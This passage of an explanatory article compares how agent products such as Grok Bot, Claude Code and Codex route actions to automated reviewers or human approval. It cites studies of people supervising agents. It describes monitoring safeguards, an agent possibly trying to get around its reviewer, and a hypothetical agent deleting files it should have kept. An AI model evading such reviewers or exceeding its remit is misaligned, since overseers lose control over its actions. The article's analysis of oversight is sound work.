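The same problem could easily arise in the studio. Suppose the owner asks a Bot to clear out the old quotes in a folder that a freelancer also uses, but doesn't mention that the freelancer's quotes must stay. Deleting old quotes matches the request, so the reviewer may let it run without sending a card to the owner, the only person who could have spotted the mistake. Even if a card did appear, listing 30 file names, the owner might not recognise which were the freelancer's. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes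 this as a new difficulty with approving agents' work, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Adding "delete only the quotes I wrote" to the request would help the Bot, the reviewer and the owner.

The model has the advantage of checking the fiftieth action as carefully as the first, but the user knows things that nobody wrote down. Grok Bot's user can apply that knowledge when writing the request, but afterwards mostly when the reviewer has already found a reason to request approval.

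### People supervising an agent on a screen

People can also catch what a reviewer misses by watching the agent work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern when they supervised the agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its screen, and often missed actions that went by quickly.

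Participants also disliked an agent choosing between several reasonable options without consulting them, even if it asked before placing the order. The studio's owner could have the same experience if the approval card only covers whether to buy the printer, when the more important decision was which printer to choose.

Supervisors who spot a problem don't always manage to fix it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. In three user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions afterwards.

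*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. People were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden faults, because they made only general checks or misread the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. If so, a person who has spent months pressing Allow may be less able to judge a risky request.

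### Where OpenAI and Anthropic place the person

Both companies now offer automated review, but they differ on when to use it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main paid plans on 14 August 2026, and later extended this to all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week. Its published safety figures were only for Claude Code, so Anthropic, like the makers of Grok Bot, is relying on a model's judgment for kinds of work those tests didn't cover. In August, Anthropic said that users of its browser extension choose between approving each action themselves and letting a model block unsafe ones.

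OpenAI leaves more to the user by default. According to its September documentation, users of the desktop app must enable automated review in the settings before they can select it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer replaces the person only when Codex tries to go beyond its permitted area. Codex's requests for access to operate an application through the screen still go to the user. For websites, *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes ordinary approvals that last for one reply or one conversation, and administrators can stop staff from saving permanent ones. OpenAI also blocks some steps altogether. As of June, its computer-use feature couldn't sign in as an administrator or approve a security or privacy prompt on the user's computer.

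OpenAI's closest product to a Team Bot is probably the workspace agent, which colleagues share and which can run on a schedule. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (29 April 2026) says that actions that change data need human approval by default, though the agent's builder can change this.

| Product | Who decides by default | If a model objects to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | A model | The user usually gets a card, but the model can also deny the action |
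| Claude Code | A model | The action doesn't run, and Claude tries another way or asks the user |
| Codex | The user, at the edge of the permitted area | If the user has turned on automated review, the action doesn't run, and Codex finds a safer way or asks |
| OpenAI's computer use, when it needs access to an application | The user | Automated review doesn't replace the user's approval |
| OpenAI's workspace agents, when changing data | The user | OpenAI describes no automated reviewer for these approvals |

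As in Cursor's code editor, agents in Claude Code and Codex can often find a safer method without involving a person. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own use in which Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the permitted area and needed no review. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

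Claude Code and Codex bring a person back in when the reviewer blocks too many actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Codex stops working on the current request after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A run of denials suggests that the agent is trying to get around the reviewer or has misunderstood the job, and a person can deal with either by looking at the whole task. Grok Bot's documentation describes no similar limit.

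Codex also makes it harder to overrule the reviewer. The user has to pick the denied action from a list, the permission covers only one more attempt at that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. A Grok Bot user only has to press Allow on a card. This is quicker when the reviewer is wrong, but a tired user can approve a dangerous action as easily as a safe one.
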